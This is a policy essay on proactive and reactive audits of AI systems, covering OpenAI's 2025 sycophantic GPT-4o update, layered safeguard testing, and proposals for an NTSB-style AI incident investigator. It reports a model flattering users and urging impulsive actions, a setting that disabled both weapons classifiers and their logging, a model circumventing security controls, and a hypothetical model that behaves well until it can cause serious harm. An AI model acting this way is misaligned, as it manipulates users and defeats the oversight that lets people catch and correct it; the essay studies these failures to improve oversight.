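Suppose a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong refund in one of every 200 conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, it makes about 50 mistakes daily, each costing a customer $10. If one in ten of those customers complains, the shop gets five complaints on the first day. Even if it takes a week to find the cause, the total harm is about $3,500, which the shop can repay. A full outside audit before launch would probably cost more than that. A short run of tests would still be worthwhile, since 600 test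 conversations have about a 95% chance of revealing the fault.

Now suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of helping an attacker release a deadly disease, and that the attack would do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A proactive audit that cost $5 million and halved the risk would prevent an expected $50 million of damage in its first year. A company that relied on reactive audits might learn nothing for decades, until an attack had killed people.

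The proactive audit can't measure such a small risk by testing the whole system, because the 3/*n* bound falls too slowly, but the auditor can test the barriers separately. Suppose an attacker has to get past an identity check, a classifier and a human reviewer. If each barrier stops all of 300 realistic attempts, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the barriers fail independently, at most about one attempt in a million would get past all three. Getting the same bound by testing the whole system would take three million clean tests instead of 900.

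The weak point of testing barriers separately is the assumption that they fail independently. At Anthropic, one setting switched off both the weapons classifiers and the logging that would have shown that they were off. Auditors who test this way should therefore look hard for anything that could disable several barriers at once.

Even a frequent fault calls for a proactive audit when the people it harms can't detect it and the harm is hard to undo. A hiring tool that ranks women lower, for example, does so every day, but no applicant can see the pattern, and someone who missed a job last year can't easily get it back.

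### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In Shavell's model, using rules and lawsuits together is better in most cases where the threat of lawsuits is imperfect. The minimum standard can be lower than with rules alone, because fear of lawsuits leads many companies to exceed it. He also argues that following the rules shouldn't protect anyone from a negligence claim, since no rulebook lists every sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, passing a pre-release audit shouldn't shield a company from criticism after an incident.

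OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how each kind of check can improve the other. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, rolled out on 24 and 25 April. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

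The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company relied on the positive signals from users and launched the update.

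By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. By then, some users may have acted on the model's advice in ways they could not reverse.

OpenAI published its review on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The ratings signal and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

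The review also concluded that the company had given too little weight to the doubts the testers raised before launch. Without that proactive testing, the reactive review would not have had this evidence.

The review in turn changed the proactive checks. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user comparison looked good. The new tests guard against a repeat of the sycophancy, but the commitment to act on testers' impressions is more valuable because it could also catch faults that nobody has written a test for.

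Willison (2025), a software developer, had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". He compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after an outage, but this explanation was still a self-assessment.

There is little public evidence of how well the new criteria have worked. To judge them, an outsider would need to know which launches testers objected to and what OpenAI decided each time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company has since slowed a release because of the Hugging Face breach, but it is easier to slow a release after a public incident than because a few testers are uneasy.

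### How aviation divides the work

OpenAI ran the checks, overruled the doubts and then reviewed its own decision. In US aviation, different bodies do these jobs. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request* (2024) describes the board as an independent agency that must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country and determine the probable cause. A later NTSB letter puts its caseload at more than 1,000 domestic investigations across all kinds of transport, including one into the January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner over Washington.

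Keeping investigators separate from certifiers matters because a mistake by the certifier may have contributed to the accident. If the FAA alone had investigated the 737 MAX crashes, it would have been judging its own approval of the aircraft.

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't make the rules. In July 2026, its chair was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*. The delay is frustrating, but the arrangement means the board doesn't have to investigate accidents that its own rules failed to prevent.

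### Proposals for an AI investigator

The Hugging Face breach prompted calls for a similar body for AI. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made a detailed proposal in *The Guardian* in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Their proposed federal investigator could demand documents and testimony, would have staff to examine the systems involved, and could bring in experts such as METR. Investigations would begin only when clear triggers were met and would cover only the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information.

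One agency would also have priority, which would help both companies and investigators by avoiding duplicate inquiries. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that by September, House Democrats had sent OpenAI 23 questions, 15 states had told it to preserve evidence, 42 attorneys general had opened a broader probe, and Republican senator Josh Hawley had started his own investigation.

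Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill proposed in November would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of technology outages*).

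The best argument for such a body is that the existing investigators could demand so little. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, says that OpenAI dictated the terms of METR and Redwood Research's review, provided data on only one week and limited other access. Axios called that investigation incomplete and limited in scope. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for, which an investigator with legal powers could have required.

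### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

When investigators find a cracked part in one aircraft, they can warn every airline that flies the same type. Similarly, a fault found in one copy of an AI model may affect every other copy, because they all have the same weights. Investigators can also replay the moment of failure, as Anthropic and the UK institute did with Mythos 5. But the cause of a model's behaviour is harder to see than a crack, and those two teams still favoured different explanations. An AI board might often establish what a model did and which safeguards were missing, but not why the model did it.

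AI investigators would find it harder to get evidence than aviation investigators do. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Even so, the NTSB can miss evidence. Boeing took part in the investigation of TWA Flight 800, a 747 that exploded near New York in 1996, but the NTSB learned only later of a Boeing study of flammable vapour in the fuel tanks of military 747s. An AI investigator would depend on the developer even more, because outsiders may not know which logs exist. A legal duty to keep specified logs would serve some of the purpose of a flight recorder.

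AI also changes much faster than aircraft. An aircraft type can fly for decades, so a finding that takes a year to reach can still prevent many crashes. AI developers would release several major models in that time. An AI board could publish early findings within weeks and concentrate on how companies test, contain and monitor their models, since those practices change more slowly than the models.

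### Preparing for the last failure

Critics can argue that reactive audits only prepare a company for the failure it has just had. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, but the next harmful update may have a different fault. And if a catastrophe is irreversible, learning its cause afterwards does little good.

Investigators don't have to wait for serious harm. The 2026 evaluation incidents exposed serious faults while doing limited damage, so the audits that followed could come before a worse accident. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential as AI capabilities improve, so investigators should have many to study.

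Audits can draw on near misses only if someone reports them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress set up a federal system for reporting AI incidents, so that agencies can spot patterns before harm becomes widespread. It considers the existing public databases, including one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, too limited in scope and reliability for government use. California's SB 53 leaves out many near misses, because three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. OpenAI has asked Congress for a broader rule that would require written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web.

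In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, objected that disclosure rules can backfire by producing little useful information, and that reports could lead to lawsuits. He prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Jeanmarie, of the Future Society, replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk of litigation, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. That holds if a company reports a near miss and fixes the cause, but if it does nothing after reporting, it has created evidence against itself. US law already keeps the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause out of damages suits, and a similar rule for AI investigations would make companies less afraid to cooperate.

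Near misses warn only of failures that also happen on a smaller scale. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm would produce no near misses, and neither would an attacker who succeeded on the first attempt. Companies would have to find those dangers with proactive audits.
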